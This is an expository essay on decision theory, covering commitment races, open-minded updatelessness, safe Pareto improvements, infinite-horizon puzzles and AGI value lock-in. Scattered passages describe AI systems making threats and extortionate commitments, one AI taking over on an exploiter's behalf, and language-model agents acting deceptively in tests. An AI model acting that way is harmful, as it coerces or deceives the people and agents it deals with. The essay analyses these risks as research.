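In Soto's preferred version, the small reasoner keeps learning, but much more slowly than the large one. Each policy therefore lasts a long time, though not forever. If the small reasoner takes 200 weeks to work out the digit of pi, the agent will pay the weekly predictor $20,000 and then stop. Soto conjectures that any problem this approach can't solve is unsolvable in principle, because learning and coordination conflict. The approach doesn't specify how slowly the small reasoner should learn.

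Whether the farmer sends the last shipment depends on the pace of its slow reasoner. If the farmer learned about its land recently, the slow reasoner still gives an even chance that the land will fail, and the farmer ships. If the farmer has known for a long time, the slow reasoner has caught up, and the farmer keeps its grain. A neighbour that can foresee this will rely on the pact only while the delay lasts.

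## Early commitments against other agents, and later discoveries

The farmer and its neighbour both gain when each can foresee what the other will do, but rivals may not. If two agents want incompatible things, each may gain by committing first, and an agent that waits to learn more may have to take what is left.

Game theorists study this with a game called Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is far worse for both than giving way. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

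| Driver's choice | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dare | 0 | −10 |

A driver that is sure what the other will do should do the opposite. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and the payoffs don't favour either outcome. A driver that is unsure should dare only if it thinks the other's chance of daring is below 1 in 19.

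Suppose one driver throws its steering wheel out of the window while the other watches. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the other does, taking −1 rather than −10. The first driver gets its best outcome by giving up an option. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage, and adds that a commitment is valuable only if others believe it. A driver that throws out its wheel unseen gains nothing and can no longer swerve to avoid a crash.

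### Commitment races

If the first driver to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can lead agents to commit long before they have thought carefully enough. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice produced their options. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless its reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do.

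Which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it decides how to act, not on which decides earlier. In a game of chicken, a driver that works out today that its rival will throw away the steering wheel tomorrow has as much reason to swerve as one that sees it happen. Merely thinking about a rival can give an agent reason to yield, since even a rough guess at the rival's strategy is information about it.

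Once a driver knows that its rival can't swerve, it does better to use that knowledge than to ignore it. But the driver is harmed earlier if the rival commits because it expects the driver to find out and give way. The rival would have no such reason to commit against a driver known never to look. So an agent that is about to think harder about a rival may prefer to commit first, based on what it already believes.

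Suppose a driver expects the other driver to bind itself first if it waits. Waiting is then worth −1. Binding itself now is worth 0 if the other driver is still free to respond, and −10 if the other has already bound itself unseen. Binding is therefore better if the chance that the other has already done so is below 10 per cent. If both drivers put that chance at 5 per cent, each expects to lose 0.5 by binding itself and 1 by waiting, so both bind themselves and crash. Each acted sensibly given its own estimate, which neither thought it had time to check.

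DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that could each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. An escape clause that drops the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one might help, but each system may leave it out, expecting a rival that sees the clause to demand more.

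Agents can also lock themselves into conflict without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose they have 100 units of land to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first system has no use for more than 50 units, while the second values every unit equally. The Nash solution gives them 50 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, or 33.3 units for the first and 66.7 for the second.

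Each system then claims what its own rule allows, but the claims add up to 116.7 units. If the two had adopted each other's rules, their claims would have left 16.7 units to spare. There are respectable arguments for both rules, and the systems might have settled on either if they had talked first. In Kokotajlo's story, they meet many years after committing and find themselves locked into all-out war.

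Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

### Whether rational agents would race

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races arise only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed rival. Suppose two people can share $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then get slightly less than $5 on average, however early they committed to the demand.

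A similar response works in Chicken. If both drivers regard swerving together as the fair outcome, a driver can respond to a rival committed to driving on by also driving on with a probability slightly above 5 per cent. The rival then expects to lose slightly more by driving on than the 0.5 it would lose if both swerved, so a rival that foresees this has no reason to make the commitment. If the rival drives on anyway, the driver's expected payoff is about −1.45, compared with −1 for swerving. The response also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the other person sincerely thinks $6 is fair, the two will fail to agree about one time in six, which is much better than certain conflict.

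Kokotajlo agreed that this behavior is sensible, but pointed out that an agent that behaves this way falls outside his definition. Once the demand is fixed, accepting the remaining $4 has better consequences than risking it. He was not confident that people would build AI systems to reason as Yudkowsky does, because under the standard accounts of rationality, an agent should choose the best response to whatever the other side is doing.

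Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed stuck at about the same place. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's response to one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it plausible that agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or settle into a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

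Yudkowsky's answer in the exchange works well for games in which everyone can see what is fair, but it helps less in the land case, where the two systems disagree about what is fair.

Kokotajlo has since given some reasons for hope. Aggressive commitments work only against agents that give way. If many agents have acquired defences against exploitation, through evolution, culture or design, a bully will waste its resources on fights. An agent might also keep learning about the world in general while putting off thinking about particular rivals, so that it eventually makes commitments with better judgement. Dai was less hopeful. People often give in to threats, he wrote, and AI systems that learn from people may do the same. Exploitation could also become much worse than it is now, because a future exploiter wouldn't need its victims' labour. It could demand that they build an AI system loyal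 to it and let that system take over.

Another commenter suggested that a driver can defeat a rival's commitment by wearing a blindfold. If neither driver can see the other, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfolded driver is still visible to its rival, and that putting on a blindfold commits the driver to act on its prior. If two blindfolded drivers each think the other has less than a 1 in 19 chance of daring, both will dare and crash.

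An agent might try to stay out of the race by making only the general commitment discussed above, to act as an earlier self would have bound it to act. Kokotajlo sees a difficulty in deciding how much this imagined earlier self knows. If it knows everything the agent knows now, including that a rival has already made a threat, it will recommend giving in, but if it knows too little, it will recommend commitments that look stupid in retrospect.

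### Discovering a possibility one had never conceived

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that the imagined earlier self should know about every possibility the agent can now conceive of, but not which of them turned out to be actual. Awareness growth means becoming able to conceive of a possibility to which one had assigned no probability at all. For example, a player may discover halfway through a board game a rule they had never imagined. The earlier an agent commits, the more such discoveries it is likely to make afterwards.

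In their model, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first, after perfectly predicting her response. It dares if she would then swerve, and swerves if she would dare anyway. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. If she is updateful, she will swerve when she sees it dare, so it dares and she gets −1. If her policy is always to dare, the predictor swerves and she gets 0.

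Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever Alice's policy is. Let p be her prior probability of facing one. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one. If she swerves whenever she sees the predictor dare, both kinds will dare and she gets −1.

| Response to seeing the predictor dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value by the prior |
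|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy only if p is greater than 1/10. If p is 2 per cent, daring is worth −0.2, so an updateless Alice will dare. On the rare occasions when she then sees the predictor dare, she can infer that it is crazy, but she drives into it anyway. She is in much the same position as the agent that can see the bomb.

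That assumes Alice knew about crazy predictors from the start. Suppose instead that she has only ever thought of normal ones. She adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0, but then she sees the predictor dare, which she had believed was impossible. It now occurs to her that some predictors dare regardless of what she does. Her prior doesn't include this possibility, so she can't apply the ordinary rule for updating or use the prior to judge whether her policy is still a good one.

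### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

An agent is closed-mindedly updateless if it ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. A closed-minded Alice drives on as if crazy predictors didn't exist. She is dynamically consistent, and nobody can change her behavior by giving her new ideas, but her plan is limited by the possibilities she was aware of when she made it. If she discovers that the rules forbid the act it prescribes, she will need another way to decide what to do.

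An open-mindedly updateless agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities. It asks what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it could have conceived of everything it can now. Under what Macé and colleagues call ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, the agent then follows the policy that is best according to this revised prior.

If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of one half, daring has an expected value of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. But if she decides on 2 per cent, she dares and crashes, as her closed-minded counterpart would. She has revised her prior to include a new possibility, but she still doesn't condition on having seen the predictor dare.

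The farmer with the grain pact could make a discovery of this kind by realising for the first time that a neighbour might send grain to everyone, even people who never send any back. By the earlier figures, shipping is worth 20 with either kind of neighbour, while keeping the grain is worth 25 if the neighbour gives to everyone and 0 if it doesn't. The open-minded farmer should therefore keep its grain only if its revised prior that the neighbour gives to everyone is above 80 per cent. Learning that its own land will never fail is different, because the farmer had always considered that possible.

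The agent can choose only among policies consistent with what it has already done. If Alice thinks of crazy predictors only after throwing out her steering wheel, the idea can't help her because, like the settler that cannot leave the valley, she can no longer act on new beliefs.

### When open-mindedness invites exploitation

A normal predictor can also foresee how Alice will respond to a new idea. It knows that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors, revise her prior to one half and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1. The same predictor would have swerved if Alice had been closed-minded.

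Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some kind of adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and the policy the agent then prefers does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have. Alice can always avoid exploitation by being closed-minded. They also define a less drastic alternative, unexploitable open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent revises its policy after a discovery unless the revision would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to policies it found acceptable before.

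The two open-minded versions conflict whenever the revised p is above 1/10. Only swerving is then optimal by the revised prior, but a normal predictor can exploit any policy except daring. If Alice insists on being unexploitable, she has to dare. When p is 1/2, daring has an expected value of −5, compared with −1 for swerving.

Macé and colleagues prefer the version that is optimal by the revised prior, and say that the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice accepts her new probabilities, she has no good reason to follow a policy that is much worse by them merely because one sort of opponent would profit if she followed a better one. They add that the conflict can arise in practice, because she will discover that crazy predictors are possible whenever she meets one.

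Their comparison covers only policies that always dare or always swerve. Yudkowsky's response to unfair demands suggests a policy in between. Suppose normal predictors have the same payoffs as Alice and can foresee the probability with which she will act. If she would dare with a probability just over 10 per cent after seeing a predictor dare, a normal predictor expects to lose slightly more than 1 by daring and exactly 1 by swerving, so it swerves. Alice then gets 0 against normal predictors and an average of about −1.9 against crazy ones. This is better than always swerving if p is below about 53 per cent. With p at one half, she expects −0.95 and no normal predictor exploits her. The conflict returns if she thinks p is above about 53 per cent.

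An open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this requires at least one of three conditions: staying open-minded takes more computation, the agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse, or others treat closed-minded agents differently. The last condition could easily hold in a commitment race, because a fixed policy is easier for a rival to simulate and so makes a more effective threat.

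### Rivals that choose what an agent discovers

Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness doesn't end commitment races as long as agents can influence what their rivals become aware of. A bully could threaten an open-minded agent because the threat would make the agent think of bullies who carry out their threats, and then give in. He also saw a resemblance to his original problem. Agents that never update on what they observe still have to develop their hypotheses by thinking, and those that stop thinking earlier can gain an advantage.

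One reply was that the open-minded agent gives in only when it would have wanted to from the start. If Alice had always known about crazy predictors and thought them common enough, her best policy would have been to swerve. A rival therefore has an incentive to tell her only things she would have wanted to know anyway. On this view, an open-minded agent also has less reason to commit early out of fear of its own thoughts, since thinking of more possibilities brings it closer to the prior it should have had.

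This is a good defence if Alice eventually becomes aware of everything relevant, but a rival can choose what to show her. Suppose there are eleven kinds of predictor: a crazy kind that dares regardless, and ten that respond to her policy. Suppose also that she gives equal probability to every kind she knows of, a rule that Macé and colleagues use in a deliberately unrealistic example. If she knew all eleven, she would give the crazy kind a probability of 1/11 and keep daring. If she knows only one responsive kind and a rival makes her aware of only the crazy kind, she gives it a probability of 1/2 and swerves. She has learned something true and revised her prior as the theory recommends, but she has abandoned a policy she would have kept had she known all eleven kinds.

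Alice could protect herself by allowing for possibilities she hasn't thought of, especially when a rival has raised the possibility she is considering. To do that, she needs a way of setting probabilities that depends less on how many possibilities she knows. Macé and colleagues leave this open, but they hope to extend their account to agents that discover better principles for setting priors. They note that it isn't clear such principles exist.

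### Probabilities for new possibilities

Philosophers have asked how someone's probabilities should change when their awareness grows. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* distinguishes expansions, in which a person thinks of an entirely new possibility, from refinements, in which an old possibility splits into finer ones.

The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø put forward in 2013. It requires the ratios between a person's old probabilities to stay the same. In one of Pettigrew's examples, you think your friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. You then acquire the concept of a leftist. If you give "leftist" a probability of 1/5, the rule scales the others down to 3/15, 2/15 and 7/15. But the rule doesn't determine what probability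 "leftist" should get, so it doesn't help Alice, who had thought of only one kind of predictor. She has no ratios to preserve, and any value of p is consistent with the rule.

The rule also has counterexamples. In a case from Anna Mahtani, you are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you give a probability of one half to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The rule requires the ratio between the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay at one to one, so you must give zero probability to the singer being the other tenant, which is plainly wrong.

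Pettigrew adds a case in which you assign a probability of one third each to Jan being liberal, centrist and conservative, purely because you have no information. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably assign one quarter to each of the four views, because you would have done so if you had known about them all along. "Liberal" is then twice as probable as "conservative", although they started out equal. Open-minded updatelessness requires this kind of reasoning, which breaks the rule.

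Pettigrew then examines what six arguments for ordinary updating imply about awareness growth. They all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different rules for new possibilities. One allows any probabilities, another imposes modest limits, and the third ties new probabilities to old ones much too strictly. He concludes that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than responses to evidence. The problem doesn't arise for philosophers who think that a person's total evidence always determines one correct set of probabilities, because on their view the old probabilities are irrelevant.

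De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism against the common objection that it can handle new possibilities only by using a catch-all, such as "something I haven't thought of", and that catch-alls are defective. De Canson argues that the orthodox theory is well suited to awareness growth, which consists in becoming better able to tell possibilities apart. If Alice's old beliefs already included some broad possibility that covers crazy predictors, its probability would set an upper limit on p, but she would still have to decide how much of that probability to give them.

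If Pettigrew is right, two equally rational Alices could settle on 5 per cent and 50 per cent, and one would drive into the predictor while the other swerved. An agent that follows open-minded updatelessness knows which question to ask after a discovery, but the answer can depend on a number that no accepted rule determines.

### Commitments between AI systems

People seldom get into disastrous commitment races, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo expects this to be easier for AI systems, since they might alter their own code. They might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations.

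This ability also has good uses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that rational parties sometimes fail to cooperate because they can't make credible commitments. It recommends building commitment devices for AI agents, perhaps by connecting them to existing ones such as escrow payments and legal contracts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitment "dual-use". An AI system could win people's trust by committing to erase private information, but the same ability could make extortion and brinkmanship more effective and prevent anyone from intervening when the stakes are high.

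Making commitments conditional on one another removes some of the danger. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains, two players in a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation stable if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does. But each has to reveal its strategy or source code, which may be impractical. *Conditional Recall* notes that an agent may not be able to inspect all of another agent's code, and that the other agent's owner could change the code after the inspection.

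Evidence about present systems is thin and mixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites tests in which language-model agents played games where they could read one another's programs. The agents cooperated in some cases and acted deceptively in others. The paper also cites a theoretical result that letting agents simulate one another can make them worse off, because simulation makes new threats possible.

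### Safe Pareto improvements

Two rivals may be able to make conflict less harmful without agreeing on who should give way. They could do this with a safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. This is a commitment that guarantees at least one party ends up better off and none worse off, however they would otherwise have behaved.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which the second player can also concede. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

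| First player | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player will never concede, because it always does better by swerving. The players could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. But neither will accept if each expects to dare successfully and get 5.

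They can instead commit to a substitute game. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and they do what they had agreed to do for that pair of answers.

| First player writes | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| "Swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second player concedes and the first hands over 3 of its 8 units. If both write "dare", they use a random device that makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise. Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. A player that would have dared in the original game should therefore write "dare". Whatever they write, neither gets less than it would have from the corresponding acts in the original game, and at least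 one gets more.

The rescaling matters because making crashes less harmful can backfire without it. The original game has a stable outcome in which each player dares one time in six and gets about 2.67 on average. If the players agreed only to reduce the crash penalty from 9 to 2, each would dare two times in five and average only 2.2. In the substitute game, they still write "dare" one time in six, and each averages about 3.83.

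DiGiovanni discusses two other forms this could take between AI systems. Agents might agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to honour the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. Or an agent might give its successor a surrogate goal, something otherwise unimportant that the successor cares about slightly more than its original goal. Anyone threatening the successor would then have reason to target the unimportant thing, and carrying out the threat would destroy nothing the original agent valued.

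Such agreements rest on the assumption that the parties will treat a rescaled game like the original, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states explicitly. Some games also leave no room for improvement. If the second player couldn't concede, the payoffs in this example could add up to at most 6, and they already total 6 whenever exactly one player dares. Those outcomes would have to stay as they are, and the only rescaling that keeps them fixed also keeps the crash at −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can often get round this by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the players write.

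Even where an improvement exists, each party has to want to take part. DiGiovanni points out that an agent might demand more once it knows conflict will be less harmful, and that a rival that foresees this may refuse to join. One remedy is for each side to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part, provided the other can verify this. The parties might also favour different improvements, which would replace the old bargaining problem with a new one.

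Timing is also a difficulty, because an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers will accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal for any later conflict.

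## Commitments over very long timescales

An immortal agent has no final day by which it must act. This is a problem because ordinary decision rules work only when there is a best option, and an endless list of options may not have one.

### The wine that never stops improving

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. When should its owner drink it?

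Suppose the owner is immortal and the wine is worth n units after n years. The wine gains one unit of value each year, so the owner always waits another year. The owner never opens the bottle and so gets nothing, although opening it after one year would have yielded one unit.

The owner's mistake is to compare opening the bottle this year with opening it next year without asking what it will do next year. It should open the bottle now if it would otherwise wait forever, but it should wait if it would open the bottle next year. An owner that can't settle its later choices keeps switching between these two answers.

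If a wine gains one unit of value every year, an owner that can bind itself to drink it after 1,000 years will get 1,000 units. Waiting one more year would have given it 1,001, and whatever date it picks, a later one would be better. The updateless formula has the same problem, because it prescribes the policy with the highest expected value, and no such policy exists here. Comparing whole policies still helps, since it shows that waiting forever is no better than pouring the wine away.

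Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss several puzzles of this kind. In one, God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life approaches a ceiling, they suggest picking a number large enough to get close to it. If the value grows in proportion to the length of the life, there is no ceiling to approach, and they only rank the choices, so that two years is better than one. Meacham permits any act that comes within a tiny margin of the ceiling or, if there is no ceiling, any act worth at least some enormous amount. Decision theory doesn't supply the margin or the amount, so someone still has to choose them.

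Even a small risk of losing the bottle removes the puzzle. If the bottle has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each year, the owner should open it after about a century, because by then another year's improvement is not worth the risk. The puzzle therefore concerns agents whose horizon is truly endless, since an agent that knows it will live for exactly a million years can open the bottle on the last day.

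In another of these puzzles, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven, which he will enjoy once he stops. Every evening God offers him the same deal, and he always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. If he had bound himself to stop after 100 days, he would have had 200 days in Heaven. An agent that reinvests everything it has for a larger payoff later can make the same mistake.

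### Infinitely many good choices

This paper also introduces Satan's apple, the case in which Eve accepts every piece and loses Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, Eve decides all at once which pieces to take, and Satan argues that she must take them all, because each is worth taking whatever she does about the others.

This kind of argument works when there are finitely many options. If your green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shoes, shirts and so on, the best outfit must include them. But the argument works only if there is a best option, and Eve has none, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. She can therefore reject Satan's conclusion and take some large finite number of pieces, since the first ten already give her 99.9 per cent of the apple.

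In the other version, Eve decides about one piece at a time, and what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice will affect later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. If she thinks her present choice won't affect later ones, causal decision theory requires her to take every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this conclusion and compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

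An evidential decision theorist could disagree. If the advisers reason alike, an adviser who refuses his piece has evidence that the others are refusing theirs. An updateless agent also avoids the disaster, because it scores "take every piece" as a single policy worth −9. Its advantage here comes entirely from judging policies instead of acts, since Eve gets no new information to update on.

Binding saves Eve only if it is extremely reliable, as Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and his colleagues. Suppose she resolves to refuse every piece after the millionth, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one anyway. Over infinitely many offers, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

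The same arithmetic applies to any promise an agent must keep repeatedly. If the chance of a lapse is one in ten million on each occasion, the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise a million times without a lapse, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance of keeping it a hundred million times. To have a good chance of lasting forever, a commitment has to become more reliable as it ages. If the chance of a lapse starts at one in ten million and halves after each occasion, the chance of ever lapsing is at most two in ten million.

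In an endless life, an agent's policy can also matter a great deal even though no single choice affects the outcome. In another case from the same paper, Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer can affect whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Fred could have formed an intention that made him more likely to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't, they say, he made no irrational decision.

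These cases also affect the argument that an agent should keep its plans to avoid a sure loss. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines attempts to solve the apple puzzle by letting agents bind themselves to a plan or by giving a better account of how they deliberate. It concludes that if these attempts fail, money pump arguments are invalid, because agents whose preferences have no obvious defect can still be pumped. So a sure loss may not show that an agent with infinitely many choices reasoned badly. But an agent that will make a billion choices before it dies still has a best plan if it has finitely many options at each step, and it still has good reason to want to be able to follow that plan.

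### When only the date changes

Plans can also fail over a long life because the agent cares less about what is further away. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that an agent may abandon its best plan even if it learns nothing and everything turns out as it expected. Judged at time τ, a plan that provides consumption C(t) at each time t is worth

∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt

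Here u is the value of the consumption when it happens, T is the end of the period, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the consumption is. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to that date because it is his birthday, its importance doesn't change as it approaches, but if he cares less about it because it is months away, its importance will grow.

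Suppose an agent gives a benefit t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It can have either 100 units of benefit in year 10 or 150 in year 12.

| When the agent judges | 100 units at time 10 | 150 units at time 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 100/11 = 9.1 | 150/13 = 11.5 |
| Time 7 | 100/4 = 25 | 150/6 = 25 |
| Time 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/3 = 50 |

At time 0 the agent plans to wait for the 150 units. After time 7 it prefers the 100 units, and at time 10 it takes them, even though its beliefs about the two payoffs never changed.

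Exponential discounting, which multiplies a benefit's weight by the same factor k for every year of delay, avoids the reversal. If k is 0.9, the 150 units are worth 42.4 at time 0 and the 100 units are worth 34.9. At time 10 they are worth 121.5 and 100, so the larger payoff is ahead by the same ratio at both dates. Strotz proved that, when weights depend only on the length of the delay, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that an agent will confirm its earlier plans.

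*"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits Strotz as the first behavioural scientist to suggest that people don't discount exponentially and so have to plan around predictable changes in their own preferences. He thought it irrational to keep to a plan just because it looked best at an earlier date.

An agent that scored policies by both the probabilities and the weights it had at time 0 would wait for the 150 units. But the usual defence of updateless choice doesn't cover this case, because the earlier and later selves know the same things but want different ones, unlike in counterfactual mugging, where they differ only in what they know. A defender therefore has to explain why the agent's preferences at time 0 should take priority over its later ones.

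Consistent discounting also has a drawback over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away has a weight of about 0.00004. An agent that discounts like this will stick to its plans but hardly care whether they last for very long. Giving every date the same weight is also consistent, since k is then 1, but it brings back the wine problem.

Inconsistent discounting can even keep the owner of the wine from waiting forever. With weights of 1/(1 + t), drinking after n years is worth n/(n + 1) when judged from the start, so a later date always looks better. But after two years, drinking immediately is worth 2 and waiting another year is worth only 3/2, so the owner opens the bottle. If it could have bound itself to a date at the start, it might have chosen one a billion years away.

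### Staking everything on a prior

Soto suggests that updateless agents might not last. He describes updatelessness as a very risky bet on expected value, at least in the conflicts he thinks most likely, such as games of Chicken. Agents that keep updating might last longer, much as cautious bettors outlast those who try to maximise their expected wealth.

The cautious bettors follow the Kelly rule, which sets each stake to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. On an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, they stake a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth, which is a fifth when p is 60 per cent. Suppose two bettors each start with $1 and make 100 of these bets, one staking everything each time and the other staking a fifth.

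| After 100 bets | Stakes everything | Stakes one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having any money left | about 7 × 10⁻²³ | 100% |
| Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | $0 | about $7.50 |
| Average wealth | about $83 million | about $50 |

In practice, the first bettor will go broke. Its average final wealth comes entirely from the tiny chance that it wins all 100 bets and ends up with 2¹⁰⁰ dollars.

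However, this contrast doesn't depend on whether an agent updates. Nobody is predicting how much the agents will stake, so an updateless agent and an updateful agent with the same prior and values will make the same bets. Both will stake everything if they value every dollar equally, or a fifth of their wealth if they value wealth by its logarithm.

The comparison fits Soto's concern better if the prior is wrong. Suppose the true chance of winning is 40 per cent. A bettor that is certain it is 60 per cent, and so keeps staking a fifth of its money, will typically have about 0.2 per cent of its starting money left after 100 bets. A bettor that learns from its losses will stop, but so would an updateless agent with a broad prior, because "stop if you keep losing" is a good policy under that prior. The danger comes from fixing a prior that leaves out the truth or gives it almost no weight.

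Aggressive commitments can also destroy an agent whose prior is accurate. Alice dares when she thinks only 2 per cent of predictors are crazy. If every crash were fatal, she would have a 13 per cent chance of surviving 100 encounters. Whether daring was still her best policy would depend on how much she valued the rest of her life, which the earlier payoff of −10 may greatly understate. But Soto adds that updateful agents may lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. He doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

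Even if updateful agents were more likely to survive for a million years, this wouldn't show that they choose better. The bettor that stakes everything knows it will almost certainly be ruined, and accepts this for a tiny chance of an immense fortune. That is a strange way to value money, but given those values the bet isn't a mistake. If an agent values its own survival, its best policy under the prior will take fewer risks than the bettor's.

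### Whether a commitment could hold for ages

For most of history, nobody could make a commitment that would reliably hold for even a thousand years. People die, their successors want other things, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. In the 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove these limits. They call a feature of society locked in once an event has made its long-run future much less uncertain.

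MacAskill retells and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and military, and store copies of the AGI in many places. As later systems learned and changed, the power could reload the original to check whether they were still faithful. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

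Finnveden and colleagues add that digital error correction could preserve the original almost perfectly for billions of years, and that many copies with slightly different histories could vote to cancel out random drift. They conclude that a dominant institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though alien civilisations or a lack of usable energy could stop it.

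They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Their argument assumes that people learn to give an AGI the goals they intend, which no one yet knows how to do reliably. Learning might also change a system's values, as it does in people. An institution could prevent that by keeping its systems away from unsettling ideas, but in the extreme case it would have to stop all progress in philosophy. If careful reflection led everyone to similar values, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve very different ones.

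Such an institution mainly preserves its goals. A reloaded copy can learn everything that has happened since its creation and choose using its new probabilities, so the institution can lock in its values and still update on every fact. MacAskill also describes people who might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their religion. They would be refusing to learn, which updateless choice doesn't require.

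MacAskill's other mechanisms include rulers who never die, parents or governments that choose the values of the next generation, and technology so advanced that no new invention can upset the existing order. Settling space might have a similar effect. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first may keep them indefinitely.

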